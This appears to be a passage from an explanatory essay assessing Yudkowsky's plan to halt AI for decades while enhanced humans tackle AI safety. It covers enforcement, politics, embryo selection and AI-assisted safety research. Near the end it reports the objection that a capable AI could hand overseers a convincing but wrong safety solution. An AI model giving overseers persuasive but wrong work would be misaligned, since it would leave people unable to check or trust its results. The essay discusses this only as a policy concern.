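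The plan needs the halt to last for decades. If it began in 2030 and parents selected embryos that year, the children would start research in about 2062. Governments have kept up a comparable effort once, with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Even so, four countries now outside the treaty have built nuclear weapons. AI chips come from a few factories, which helps inspectors, but training methods keep improving, so a limit on computing power that prevented dangerous models in 2030 would have to become much stricter by 2060.

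Politicians would also have to agree to a halt of 30 years or more. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down together, which is a far smaller request, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. A halt would also delay any medical and economic benefits of more powerful AI, and some people who are ill now would die waiting for them.

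No method for enhancing adults exists yet, though supporters of enhancement could answer that one would cut the wait to perhaps a decade. Yudkowsky's plan also seems to need people much more capable than today's best researchers. Choosing among ten embryos would not produce them, so the plan probably depends on iterated embryo selection or large-scale editing.

More able people would not necessarily work on AI safety, or agree with Yudkowsky about it. Many of today's most gifted scientists have chosen to build more powerful AI. Selecting for intelligence does not select for caution, and a government or company that had exceptionally able researchers might use them to gain an advantage. Some people would also object to creating children to solve a particular problem, even if those children were free to do something else.

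AI companies propose to use AI itself for safety research, which could produce results in months. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6 percent of its AI research computing power to safety, and about 12 percent of the part that AI agents used, according to Raj. Yudkowsky objects that an AI able to solve the safety problem would already be dangerous, and that people might not be able to tell a correct solution from a convincing mistake.

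More able people could help with that check even without a halt, because judging a solution is usually easier than finding one, but they would have to arrive in time. If AI reaches that level in the 2030s, the researchers who judge its work will be people who are adults now.
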